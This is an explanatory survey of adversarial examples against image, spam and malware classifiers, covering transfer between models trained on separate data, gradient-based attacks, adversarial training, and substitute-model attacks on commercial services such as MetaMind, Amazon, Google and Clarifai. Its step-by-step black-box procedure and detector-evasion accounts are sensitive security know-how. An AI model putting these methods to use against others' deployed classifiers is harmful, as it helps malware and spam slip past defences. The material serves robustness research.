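# Adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers trained on different data, and why training on perturbed samples does not stop them

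## Attacks on finished classifiers, and the idea of training against them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. The attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's training data, and often doesn't need the classifier either, because an adversarial example computed on one model often works on another, even when the two models learned from separate samples. Researchers call this transfer. The best-known defence, adding perturbed samples to the training data, protects a model only partly.

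A standard test case is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers, each between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). A neural network uses a large set of adjustable parameters, written θ, to turn these into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the output for image x fits the correct label y. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit, which is very large when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

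During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss would change with each of them, and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gives 784 numbers, one for each pixel, showing how fast the loss would rise if that pixel gained ink. From the sign of each number, the attacker can see whether adding or removing ink at that pixel would raise the loss.

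### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model without changing its training data or parameters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) works through an example with PDF files that carry malicious code. The detector counts keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attacker adds keywords typical of harmless documents until the detector lets the file through.

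A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of spam messages that contain long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam, and blocks legitimate email. Screening the training set can help against poisoning but not against evasion, which plants no samples there. Backdoor attacks have elements of both, since the attacker plants a trigger pattern during training and shows it to the model again at test time. Transfer between independently trained classifiers, as discussed here, concerns evasion.

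Early research on evasion focused on email. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a message past a linear spam filter, which adds up a weight for each word. The attacker misspells the words that most strongly indicate spam, or adds words that indicate a legitimate message. The belief then spread that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. As late as 2013, the designers of a nonlinear PDF detector reported that it withstood nearly every evasion they could devise. Biggio and Roli respond that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector was secure. Biggio and colleagues attacked nonlinear models using the gradient, which gives a direction in which to change the input even when the function is complicated.

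Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found similar attacks while pursuing a different question. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would switch a network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were nearly invisible. They coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered images. Both groups also tried their examples on models trained on other data, which Szegedy and colleagues did by training networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Biggio and Roli credit the PDF paper, which they both co-wrote, with showing transfer first.

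### How large a change may be

The alteration to a digit is a list of 784 numbers, written δ, and the altered image is x + δ. Two measures of the size of δ are common. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, and its value means little unless the norm and the pixel scale are also given.

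Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a max-norm budget of 0.25 on MNIST in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They considered it fair because an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of √784 × 0.25 = 28 × 0.25 = 7. But a Euclidean budget of 7 also lets an attacker switch 49 pixels, such as a 7 by 7 square, from no ink to full ink, while the max-norm budget doesn't allow switching even one.

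Some papers divide the Euclidean norm by the square root of the number of pixels (28 for a digit image) and report the result as a root-mean-square change per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1, while *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses values from 0 to 255, so readers have to divide the latter's figures by 255 to compare the two.

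Both norms are rough proxies for what matters, which is whether a person still reads the image correctly. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it is a large perturbation under either norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the max norm and leave fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later research.

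### Three ways to compute a perturbation

**Minimum-distortion search.** The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the smallest change that produces it. With f(x) for the classifier's answer, Szegedy and colleagues wrote the problem as:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly because the label changes abruptly, which leaves no gradient to follow. The attack instead minimises the sum c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l), where L measures the loss against the wrong label l and the constant c sets the penalty on the size of the change δ. A standard optimisation routine solves this for a series of values of c to search for a small change that still yields label l. For a neural network the answer is only approximate, because the loss has many local minima.

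Such an example lies just across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes. Biggio and colleagues thought this was a poor plan for an attacker, because the defender could undo it by slightly adjusting the decision threshold. They preferred to set a maximum distance from the original input and make the classifier as confident as possible in its wrong answer within that distance. The objection is stronger for transfer, because a different model's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, classifies the two approaches as "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget" attacks. The remaining two methods are fixed-budget attacks.

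**The fast gradient sign method.** Goodfellow and colleagues compute the whole perturbation in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Close to x, the loss changes by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄, where g₁ to g₇₈₄ are the entries of the gradient. If no pixel may move by more than ε, that sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, because hundreds of tiny changes all push it up. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) uses the loss for that answer and subtracts ε times the sign of its gradient instead of adding it.

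The method needs only one gradient calculation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation. It also relies on the loss being close to linear over the whole step, so it may fail where the loss curves.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** The remedy for bending is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each:

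xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings the image back whenever it leaves the budget. If a pixel starts at 0.40 and the max-norm budget is 0.25, it may end anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65, and if a step would take it to 0.68, the projection sets it to 0.65. Under a Euclidean budget, when δ is longer than ε, the projection scales the whole of δ down to length ε. Mądry and colleagues run the attack from many random points inside the budget to see whether some starts lead to a higher loss. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors already combined gradient steps with a projection, and Biggio and Roli consider the later method an independent rediscovery.

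Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy when an attacker perturbs each input within a stated budget, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs. PGD can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound under weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

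### Source models, target models and the transfer rate

All three methods need the gradient of a model, but not necessarily the model under attack. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a source model and then tries it on the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's parameters and can use the target as the source. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not use those parameters. One way to carry out a black-box attack is transfer, in which the attacker finds or trains a source model, sometimes a substitute fitted to the target's outputs, and hopes that an adversarial example computed on it also fools the target.

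A "black-box" attacker may know more than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli observe that an attacker who knows that a classifier tells animals apart also knows that it learned from pictures of animals. They, like Vassilev and colleagues, use a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the kind of model or a separate sample from the same distribution. Experiments on split data usually belong in this category.

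A source model is also more informative in some regions of input space than in others. Biggio and colleagues warned that its gradient can lead the attacker into regions with almost no training samples, where the data do not constrain the model and the target may well disagree with it. Their attack could include an extra term that pulled the altered input towards regions dense with legitimate samples, but this required a larger change to the input.

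The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples from the source model that the target model misclassifies, but studies calculate it differently. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images. The source model misclassifies 800 of them, and the target model misclassifies 240 of those 800 and 30 of the other 200. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define a "fooling rate" that would be 240 out of 800, or 30%. In their table of terms, they describe the same quantity as the share of images the target misclassifies, which would be 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. The share of all images that fool both models is 24%. Liu and colleagues report the target's remaining accuracy, so a low number means good transfer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for dividing by the number of successes on the source, as in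 the 30% figure, because the share that fools both models also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the source.

A transfer rate is hard to interpret without the target's error rate on unaltered inputs. If the target already misreads 5% of unaltered digits, a transfer rate of 6% is nearly all ordinary error. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly.

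The other number is the target's error under random noise of equal size. A fragile target may fail under any disturbance, in which case its errors are not evidence that the two models share a weakness. Szegedy and colleagues reported both baselines. Whether the sizes are equal depends on the norm. Gaussian noise with the same Euclidean norm as a fast-gradient perturbation will change a few pixels by much more than ε, so its max norm is larger. Adding or subtracting exactly ε at each pixel, with the sign chosen at random, matches both norms.

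### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on unaltered samples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues state the objective as:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all δ with max norm at most ε, and E is the average over the distribution of samples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is training. The algorithm perturbs each sample in a batch against the current model, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, and repeats with the next batch. It computes new perturbations each time because the old ones may no longer work on the changed model. Goodfellow and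 colleagues had earlier used a milder version, with the one-step method in place of PGD and equal weight on the clean and perturbed losses.

The formula does not depend on how δ was produced. If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, an example transferred from another model also fails, provided its perturbation is within S. This makes the approach attractive, but training uses a finite set of samples, PGD only approximates the maximum, and the objective does not cover perturbations outside S.

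Data augmentation also adds altered copies of training samples, but it does not target the model's weaknesses. It usually makes changes that the designer expects in the test data, such as small shifts, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs unlikely to occur naturally. Szegedy and colleagues add that the usual deformations come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the model has learned.

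Training on noisy copies averages the loss over δ, whereas the objective above takes the maximum, so the two methods differ more than they seem to, even when the noise fills the same budget. In 784 dimensions the difference is large. Suppose the loss has the same steepness, g, in every pixel. A perturbation whose signs all match the gradient's raises the loss by about 784 × ε × g. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is about √784 × ε × g, which is 28 times smaller and as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call noise a very inefficient way to prevent adversarial examples, and describe adversarial training as a search among the noisy copies for the few that are hard for the model to classify.

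## Experiments with models trained on separate data

An adversarial example might work because of quirks in the images its source model was trained on. To test this, researchers train two models on samples that do not overlap, compute adversarial examples on one and try them on the other. Szegedy and colleagues used this design after finding that examples transferred between models trained on the same MNIST images, since the shared images could have explained the transfer.

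### Two halves of MNIST

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three networks from scratch. Two were trained on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The third was trained on the second half and also had hidden layers of 100 and 100 units. Each network classified its own half perfectly and misclassified about 2.4% of the other half.

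Szegedy and colleagues ran a minimum-distortion search on test images, which belonged to neither half, until the source network misclassified every image. The average change was about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square), a Euclidean distance of about 28 × 0.06 = 1.7. They then gave the distorted images to the other two networks. In a second round, they scaled each perturbation up to 0.1 per pixel. The table shows how many images each network misclassified.

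| Test images | Half 1, 100–100 | Half 1, 123–456 | Half 2, 100–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| **Minimum distortion** | | | |
| Computed on half 1, 100–100 (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed on half 1, 123–456 (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed on half 2, 100–100 (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| **Stretched to 0.1** | | | |
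| Computed on half 1, 100–100 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed on half 1, 123–456 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed on half 2, 100–100 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At minimum distortion, networks trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.1% to 8.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% of images with added noise. About two percentage points of each figure come from images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

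These low rates probably rest on few images. Szegedy and colleagues write only that they distorted the test set, which has 10,000 images, but all six minimum-distortion rates between different networks match whole numbers out of 256 (67, 15, 16, 13, 21 and 21). If they used 256 images, the 5.1% rate represents 13 images, and noise would account for about six of them.

The stretched examples are much stronger evidence. Those made for a network trained on one half of the data fooled the network trained on the other half 22% to 50% of the time, while noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time. In the cases that transferred, the second network's decision boundary seems to lie only a little further out than the first's in the same direction.

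The paper gives the stretched image as:

x + 0.1 · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x′ is the minimum-distortion example. If the norm in this formula is the ordinary Euclidean one, the new perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1, or about 0.004 per pixel. That is far smaller than the perturbation it was supposed to magnify. The formula gives 0.1 per pixel only if the norm is itself a root mean square over the pixels, which must be what Szegedy and colleagues computed, since the source networks still misread every image. They also describe the increase as 40% on average, although going from 0.06 to 0.1 is a rise of about two thirds.

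The stretched examples also give a rough estimate of how much the separate data mattered. The two networks trained on half 1, which have different layer sizes, misread 96% and 98% of each other's examples. The rates are only 43% and 27% between the two networks that share layer sizes of 100 and 100 units but were trained on different images. At minimum distortion the pattern is much less clear, as one of the rates within half 1 is just 6.25%. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the experiment used only one network of each type and the rates differ a lot between the two directions.

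Transfer is likely to be imperfect even between models trained on the same data, because retraining shifts the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested this by retraining a detector with a different random seed. Examples computed on the retrained copy still transferred to the original, and an attacker who combined several copies did almost as well as one who attacked the original directly.

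### Five subsets and five kinds of classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to more samples and to classifiers other than neural networks. They cut 50,000 MNIST training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained five kinds of classifier on each set, 25 models in all:

- convolutional neural networks;
- logistic regression, which gives each pixel a weight for each digit and adds up the results;
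- linear support vector machines, which also weight the pixels but place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images;
- decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels;
- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training images and label a new image by the stored ones closest to it.

For each source model, the researchers perturbed all 10,000 test images, using settings that made the model misclassify nearly all of them. For neural networks and logistic regression, they used the fast gradient sign method with a max-norm limit of 0.3. They defined the transfer rate as the share of the perturbed images misclassified by a model of the same type trained on a different set.

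Every pair of logistic regression models had a transfer rate above 94%, and every pair of neural networks had a rate of at least 49%. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant, but none was immune. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the wide margin helps support vector machines, and that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers benefit from having no gradient. Trees may also have seemed more resistant because the attack on them made much smaller changes. In a companion experiment, it altered images by about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on neural networks and logistic regression, and the team had no way to make these changes larger.

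The rates of 49% and 94% are far higher than the 5% to 8% from 2013, but the perturbations were also much larger. Moving every pixel by 0.3 would give a root-mean-square change of 0.3, which is five times the minimum distortion in the earlier experiment and three times the stretched one. The actual change was probably nearer 0.2. In the companion experiment, a budget of 0.25 produced an average change of only 0.115, presumably because most MNIST pixels are already blank and their values cannot go any lower. If 46% of the pixels move by the full budget (0.115 / 0.25), the root-mean-square change is √0.46 times the budget, or about 0.2 for a budget of 0.3. That is still twice the stretched size, and in 2013 a smaller increase than this had multiplied the transfer rates by three to seven.

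The experiments also used different attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every image by the full amount allowed, while the minimum-distortion search stops at the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues used convolutional networks and trained each model on a third as many images.

The five-subset experiment had no random-noise control. As a rough substitute, Szegedy and colleagues had tested Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel on models trained on the full MNIST training set. Two neural networks misclassified 4.3% and 5% of the noisy images, and three linear classifiers misclassified between 11.3% and 22.7%. Sensitivity to noise is therefore unlikely to explain the transfer rates of 49% and 94%.

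A high average transfer rate is not enough for an attacker to predict which examples will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example would transfer to an unseen model.

### What a split sample rules out

In the MNIST experiments, many of one network's errors recurred in a network trained on different images. This would be unexpected if the errors came only from accidents of the first network's training sample, such as a few oddly written fours. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to one model or one selection of training images.

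Splitting the data cannot show why the errors recur, because anything the models still share could be the cause. Both halves of MNIST contain the same ten digits in the same format, and similar networks learned from them by the same procedure. Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each layer of a network could magnify a small change, but acknowledged that this did not explain transfer between training sets. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained on different subsets end up with similar weights. They also observed that models fooled by the same example often agree on the wrong label, which is hard to explain by general fragility.

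### What separate data costs the attacker

Measuring cleanly how much separate training data reduces transfer requires two source models that differ only in their training images, and one target to test both on. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*. They built two smaller datasets, A and B, from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A and B each have 15 broad classes. They share ten of these classes but no photographs. The "bird" class, for instance, includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B.

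The team trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on each dataset. They then used each ResNet to create adversarial images and tested them on both DenseNets. Each attack aimed for a chosen wrong class and could change no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. One attack pushed the ResNet's final output towards the chosen class. The other, which the team developed, also pushed the activations in its internal layers towards those that images of that class usually produce. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of images that the DenseNet misclassified, and the second is the share that it assigned to the chosen class.

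| Target model | Attack | Source trained on the same images | Source trained on separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, dataset B | Output only | 33.5% / 21.4% | 37.8% / 11.7% |
| DenseNet, dataset B | Internal layers and output | 81.8% / 78.5% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| DenseNet, dataset A | Output only | 29.9% / 19.2% | 34.8% / 11.4% |
| DenseNet, dataset A | Internal layers and output | 80.9% / 77.8% | 74.4% / 56.2% |

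When the models were trained on separate data, the output attack reached the chosen class a little over half as often as when they were trained on the same data, and the internal-layer attack's rate fell by 15 to 22 percentage points. The total error rate changed much less, and for the output attack it rose. The chosen-class figures are more informative, because a fragile model can make many kinds of errors but is unlikely to output one particular class by chance. The choice of attack mattered more than whether the models shared training data, since the internal-layer attack did far better with separate data than the output attack did with the same data.

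These figures may overstate how much training on separate photographs alone reduces transfer. One model learned from jays and magpies and the other from robins and chickadees, so their training data differed in species as well as in the individual photographs.

Transfer between object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, seems to depend less on the training data and more on the architecture. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds the right objects in the right places. Two detectors had the same architecture but different, overlapping training sets. The first was trained on the 2007 photographs and the second on the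 2007 and 2012 photographs together. Perturbations computed on the first detector cut the second's score from 61.1 to 22.2, and perturbations computed on the second cut the first's score from 58.7 to 13.1.

In a footnote, Xie and colleagues also report results for a pair of detectors with no training photographs in common. Their scores fell from 56.0 to 25.4 and from 58.7 to 30.4, a loss of about half for each detector, compared with 64% and 78% for the pair with overlapping training data. The attack also depended on the exact pattern of the perturbation. When the team shuffled a perturbation's rows and columns, which moves the changes but keeps their sizes the same, it hardly lowered the scores.

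Perturbations from the 2007 detector had little effect on a detector with a different architecture trained on the same photographs, lowering its score only from 69.1 to 66.0. On MNIST, by contrast, examples transferred easily between networks with different architectures and much less easily between networks trained on different training sets.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, found a similar dependence on architecture. For each of three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google. They trained three architectures on each set. Attacks between different architectures mostly failed, while attacks within one architecture succeeded more often, including when one model was trained on Bing photographs and the other on Google ones.

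Alecci and colleagues conclude that a different data source can also weaken an attack. However, their statistical test compares attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the other direction. It shows that the two directions differ, but not how much a different source weakens an attack. They removed duplicates only within each collection, so a photograph that both search engines returned could still appear in both collections.

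Pretraining may explain why these results conflict with those on MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while Alecci and colleagues took networks already trained on a large image collection and fine-tuned them on the new photographs. Object detectors of the type that Xie and colleagues attacked usually start from pretrained networks too. Two fine-tuned networks with the same architecture will often have started from identical weights, so only their fine-tuning data are separate. An apparent effect of architecture could then be partly an effect of those shared weights, and neither study separates the two.

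*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links transfer to shared pretraining as well as shared training data, though with only one training run per detector. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) adopts the scheme of Alecci and colleagues for comparing matched and mismatched datasets.

### Perturbations learned from X-rays and comics

In the experiments above, the source and target models had learned similar tasks from similar pictures. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues instead tried CheXNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as a source model. To attack it, they trained a second network, called a generator, that takes any image and returns a perturbed version within the budget. They trained the generator on X-rays, paintings or comics, then used it to perturb ordinary photographs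 from ImageNet and tested ImageNet classifiers on the results.

Their "fooling rate" is the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. The table gives the rates for a ResNet-50 classifier. The budget is the largest allowed max norm of the perturbation, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Budget | Gaussian noise | Generator trained on X-rays | Generator trained on comics |
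|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 33.7% |
| 16 | 25.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| 32 | 47.2% | 62.2% | 71.9% |

The generator changes more answers than noise in every row, but at the smallest budget the X-ray version leads by only four percentage points. The effect was larger on another classifier, VGG-19, where the X-ray generator changed 40.8% of answers at a budget of 10, compared with 23.6% for noise. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion come from the largest budget, where noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's answers and 47% of ResNet-50's.

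The abstract reports an even higher figure, about 99%, for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. In those tests, the generator's training images came from another domain, but the source classifier was trained on ImageNet, like the targets. Even CheXNet has some connection to ImageNet, because its developers started from a network pretrained on it.

### Classifiers with no labels in common

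In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) used a related class as a stand-in when the source model had no class for the label the attacker wanted. They gave the target model ordinary images from the source model's classes and recorded the labels it returned. If the target often labeled the source's "small vehicle" images "large vehicle", they perturbed other images so that the source would classify them as small vehicles, hoping the target would classify them as large vehicles. This method needs some queries to the target, but only to get labels, and the attacker could often guess which classes to pair.

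The main tests again used two sets of 15 broad ImageNet classes, this time with no class in common. The perturbations were computed on two source networks at once, with a budget of 16 out of 255, and tried on six target networks. In the easier test, where the two sets contained related classes, perturbations aimed at "small vehicle" made the target networks classify an average of 65.3% of images as "large vehicle", and those aimed at "lizard" made them classify 56.5% as "snake".

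Aiming at a class similar to the desired one did not always work. The target models also tended to label boats as large vehicles, but when the attack aimed at "boat", they labeled only 2.1% of the images "large vehicle", though they misclassified 59.9%. In the harder test, which had fewer related classes, the attack worked best when it aimed at "train" to produce "large vehicle" (44.8%) and at "insect" to produce "spider" (44.4%).

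Those results come from the attack on internal layers. The attack on the output alone reached the chosen class much less often, 6.2% of the time for large vehicles and 12.3% for snakes. It still made the targets misclassify 25% to 32% of the images in the easier test, but that may be little better than noise. At the same budget, Gaussian noise changed 23% to 34% of answers in the 2019 experiments, although those classifiers had 1,000 classes instead of 15.

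All the photographs in these two tests came from ImageNet, so the same people had collected and labelled the data for both the source and target models. The team therefore also used source models trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a separate collection of scene photographs. The two collections share only about ten classes. Among the other classes, the most successful attack aimed at ImageNet's "mountain tent" and made the Places365 models classify 59.5% of images as "campsite". Aiming at "daisy" made them classify 13.1% as "florist shop".

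## Attacks on commercial classification services

The source models described so far were trained on thousands of labelled images. An attacker targeting a hosted classifier, which runs on a company's computers and returns only its answers, may have no such collection. But the service labels whatever its users send, so the attacker can use those labels as training data.

### Building a substitute from the target's answers

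Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assume an attacker who sees only the label that the target gives to each input, without any probabilities. The attacker trains a substitute model on these labels and computes adversarial examples on it. For a target that reads handwritten digits, the procedure is:

1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
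2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving its pixels in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest.
5. Get the target's labels for the new images, retrain the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeat for several rounds.
6. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute and send them to the target.

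The new image in step 4 is:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓFₖ(x))

Here k is the label that the target gave to x, Fₖ(x) is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it is used to pick new images for the target to label, where the substitute's output is changing quickly and another label should be most informative. The new images don't have to fool either model. When the team chose new points with Gaussian noise instead, the substitute failed to learn, probably because noisy images are unlike real digits.

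Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the team tried generating new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, for a total of 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 after six rounds. They also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction eventually push pixels beyond full ink or no ink. With the reversals, a neural-network substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 89% of test images, compared with 78% without them.

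Some targets are harder to imitate than others. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues report that neural-network and logistic-regression substitutes agreed with four kinds of target on 65% to 89% of test images, but agreed with a decision tree on at most 63%. Support vector machines made poor substitutes, matching only 12% of a neural network's labels.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

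The first commercial target was MetaMind, whose service trained neural networks automatically on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images. After 36 hours they could use the resulting model, which classified about 95% of held-out digits correctly, but they could not see its parameters or architecture. They built one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that they drew with a laptop trackpad.

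The substitutes produced effective attacks even though their accuracies were only 81% and 67%. The team used each substitute to perturb the MNIST test images with the fast gradient sign method and a max-norm budget of 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images perturbed using the first substitute and 78.72% of those perturbed using the second. Building the substitutes took 9,600 and 6,400 labels, according to the doubling rule. The trackpad result is the stronger evidence because that substitute was trained without any images from the target's dataset.

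The team then trained MNIST classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services and built substitutes from 100 test images. The table shows the share of all 10,000 perturbed test images that each service's model misclassified. The perturbation budget was again 0.3. Both models misclassified about 8% of unaltered images.

| Queries used to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
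|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, the same kind as the substitute that produced the 96.19% rate. That result is consistent with the transfer rates above 94% between logistic regression models trained on separate MNIST samples. The team could not find out what kind of model Google used.

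Papernot and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the substitute's architecture has little effect on the attack. In a test on a local target with a budget of 0.4, nine substitute architectures gave transfer rates between 43% and 76%, and the highest came from a copy of the target's own architecture.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives the limit on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure face service as 20 requests a minute. At that rate, 800 queries take 40 minutes and 6,400 take over five hours. Once the attacker has a substitute, they can perturb any number of images without further queries. A substitute also gets around defences that only hide the target's gradient, since the attacker never uses that gradient. Other attacks query the target while constructing each example and do not depend on transfer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label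 Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests one on four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision.

Papernot and colleagues attacked only models they had created for their own accounts, and they disclosed the attacks to all three companies. They did not know how the services trained the models, but they had supplied the training data and knew the classes and image format. Someone attacking another customer's model might have to work out these details.

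### Photographs sent to Clarifai

Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a service that returns several descriptive words for each photograph. They computed adversarial examples on public networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and submitted them to Clarifai without training a substitute model on its answers. They did not know Clarifai's model or training data, and its vocabulary differed from the ImageNet classes.

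The team made one set of examples using a single network, VGG-16, and another using four networks at once. For a targeted attack on the four, they averaged the probabilities the networks gave to the chosen wrong class and changed the image to raise that average. They hoped an image that fooled several networks would be more likely to fool another.

Untargeted examples, for which any wrong label counts as success, mostly transferred from both sources, but Liu and colleagues give no percentage. For targeted examples, they report how often Clarifai's labels were irrelevant to the true subject and how often they came close to the chosen class:

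| Source of the targeted examples | Irrelevant to the true subject | Close to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

In one successful attack, the team perturbed a picture of rose hips so that the source networks would classify it as a stupa, a Buddhist monument. Clarifai's labels for the perturbed picture included "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

The team judged all the labels by eye, and each percentage is based on 100 images. The perturbations computed on four networks were also larger than those computed on VGG-16, with a root-mean-square change of about 31, compared with 24, on a scale of 0 to 255. The larger size could explain some of the rise from 57% to 76%. It is less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because in tests on local models, larger perturbations from a single network did not make the chosen label transfer more often.

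### Why a chosen label transfers less readily

An untargeted example succeeds if the target classifier gives any wrong label, and with 1,000 classes there are 999 of them. A targeted example has to produce one particular label, so it transfers only if the region of input space for that class is in roughly the same place for the source and target classifiers.

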